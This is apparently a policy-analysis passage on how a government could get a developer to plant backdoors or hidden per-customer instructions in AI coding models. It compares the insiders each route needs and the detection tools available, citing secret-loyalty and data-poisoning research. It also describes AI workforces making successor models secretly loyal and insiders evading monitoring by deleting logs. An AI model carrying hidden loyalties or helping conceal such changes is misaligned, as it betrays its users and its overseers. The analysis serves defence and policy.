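A secret request would have to go through many people before it changed a public model. If an intelligence agency asked a large developer to put the ministry's backdoor in the weights, the request would probably go first to a top executive or a security-cleared manager, who would consult a lawyer. Someone would have to write the flawed examples, and someone else might have to add them to the training data. The developer's testers would then examine the model's coding, and its safety researchers would look for strange behavior. The process would repeat with the next version unless the backdoor carried over.

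A hidden instruction attached to one customer's requests would involve fewer people.

| Task | Backdoor in the public weights | Hidden instruction for one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it | A top executive and probably a lawyer | An executive, or a manager acting alone |
| Carry it out | Engineers who prepare data and run the training | One or two engineers who control the servers |
| Review the work | Data reviewers, testers and safety researchers | Colleagues who check changes to the servers |
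| Keep quiet | Everyone who knows, through each new version | Everyone who knows, while it is in use and afterwards |

No public record gives the number of people who would have to take part knowingly. A plausible minimum is about half a dozen for the backdoor and two or three for the instruction. Dozens of other employees might come across the backdoor by chance.

One person can change a hosted model if nobody enforces the rules. In May 2025, after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process and altered Grok's system prompt. Users noticed the change within hours because it was absurd and affected everybody. An instruction that slightly worsened the code Grok wrote for one ministry would have been much harder to notice. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising closer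 checks on employees who change them.

Automated engineering reduces the number of people needed to make a hidden change. Banerjee and Aarne quote the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as saying that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. A model that can write software can also write training examples, run the training and test the result. Davidson and colleagues warn that a chief executive could eventually order an AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal without any other human knowing. That model could do the same to its successors. An agency would then need to persuade or threaten only the chief executive, because no engineers who might resign in protest would be involved.

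Developers have not reached that point, since people still direct and check much of the work. They can also train their models to refuse such orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, though senior staff may be able to use versions that rarely refuse anything. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that if an insider has to instruct an AI doing the research, the instruction will probably be in plain language, so a company could catch the plot by monitoring what its staff ask its models to do. That works only if the insider can't switch off the monitoring or delete the logs, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict access controls that apply to executives too.

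### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can change a hosted model for one customer and change it back the next day. The tools for this are already in common use. Companies often test different versions on different users, and Anthropic uses a classifier to send some Fable 5 requests to another model, though it tells the user. If a developer secretly did this for an agency, Microsoft's scanner wouldn't help, because it doesn't work on a model that the auditor can reach only through the developer's service.

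The ministry would still have the code that the model wrote, and its programmers could find the flaws months later, after the instruction was gone. But they would have trouble proving where the flaws came from, because human programmers and models with no such instruction make the same mistakes.

People keep copies of open-weight models, so an agency that put a backdoor in one would have to hide it from tools that don't exist yet. Khilar's method, for example, appeared in November 2026, after millions of people had downloaded models that researchers can now test with it. If somebody found the backdoor, the copies would be evidence that the developer couldn't delete. An agency that cares about deniability would therefore have good reason to prefer hosted models. The Pentagon has part of the protection that comes from holding a copy, because Anthropic can't alter the Claude models it has delivered.

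The strongest American open-weight model in early December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo. Other American open-weight families include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron and Olmo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. All of them trail the best closed models, but they are probably good enough for a ministry that mainly wants help with login pages.

### What buyers and auditors can check

Many developers let business customers choose a fixed version of a hosted model, identified by a date or number. This protects the customer from unannounced updates to the weights, as long as the developer keeps its word. It doesn't stop anyone from adding a hidden instruction, changing a filter or sending the customer's requests elsewhere. Developers also retire old versions, so the customer eventually has to move to a new one.

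Published file hashes (the checksums described earlier) give better assurance for open-weight models, but a model released with a backdoor still has a valid hash. A hash also doesn't help a ministry that rents an open model from a hosting company. In 2024, Irena Gao and colleagues at Stanford tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of Meta's original weights. The likely causes were innocent, such as compressing the model to save money, but customers wouldn't have known.

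Special hardware could give users of hosted models a check similar to a hash. Since 2024, Apple has published records of the software on some of its AI servers, and an iPhone sends data to one of those servers only after verifying that the server is running a recorded version. A developer could do the same for weights and system prompts. Customers would then know that they were getting the same model as everyone else, but not whether that model contained a hidden change.

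The ministry can do one test by itself. It can send the same programming tasks from its own account and from an account that nobody could connect to it, and compare the results. This could expose an instruction aimed at the ministry's account, but it could expose a backdoor triggered by something in the tasks only if the ministry also varied their wording. The ministry would need hundreds of programs from each account to detect a modest rise in flaws.

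A ministry could also have a different company's model check the code. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends this because one principal is unlikely to control several developers at once. That assumption is weaker when the principal is the US government, which has leverage over every American developer. A ministry worried about Washington should therefore use a French or Chinese model as the checker. That model may still miss a subtle flaw, but it is unlikely to conceal one on the NSA's behalf.

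Independent auditors could do much more if they had the weights, the training data and the server logs. Their tools would still make errors, and each audit would cover only the version and days examined. Auditors would also need to be independent of the US government. FAI's *Conflict of interest* points out that the only agencies in a position to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the developers. A foreign ministry could hardly rely on the US government to certify that it had not interfered with a model. The outside audits that companies promised under the White House accord mainly cover other dangers. An auditor chosen by several governments would be more convincing, but American developers have little reason to give one access to their most valuable files.

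Training records would help an auditor find out who added what to a model, and when. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of all training data and its origins. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was.

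This works less well when poison is rare. In the last of those samples, the monitor gave its highest rating to about 2% of the harmless conversations. At that rate, it would flag around five million harmless documents in the largest training set Souly and colleagues used, and at most 250 poisoned ones. Records can also be incomplete, and they don't cover instructions that someone adds after training. Few outsiders can inspect a leading developer's records. Olmo is an exception, because the Allen Institute publishes its training data and code along with the weights.

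Employees may be best placed to detect such a change, if they can speak safely. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A few insecure programs in a foreign ministry would rarely meet that definition. The law also can't release engineers with security clearances from federal secrecy rules, and it doesn't help if the people who know about the change approve of it.

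A company can also state that its products have no backdoors. Nvidia did so for its chips in August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned it to explain alleged security risks. Such a statement has some value because a company that lies to customers risks lawsuits and a ruined reputation. If it repeats the statement every year and then stops, customers will notice. But the executives who sign it may not know what one of their engineers has done, or what was in a dataset that an agency supplied. The wording also matters, since a denial like RSA's covers only the company's intentions. A useful statement would cover requests for changes as well as the changes themselves, include changes made for single customers, and name the person who checked.
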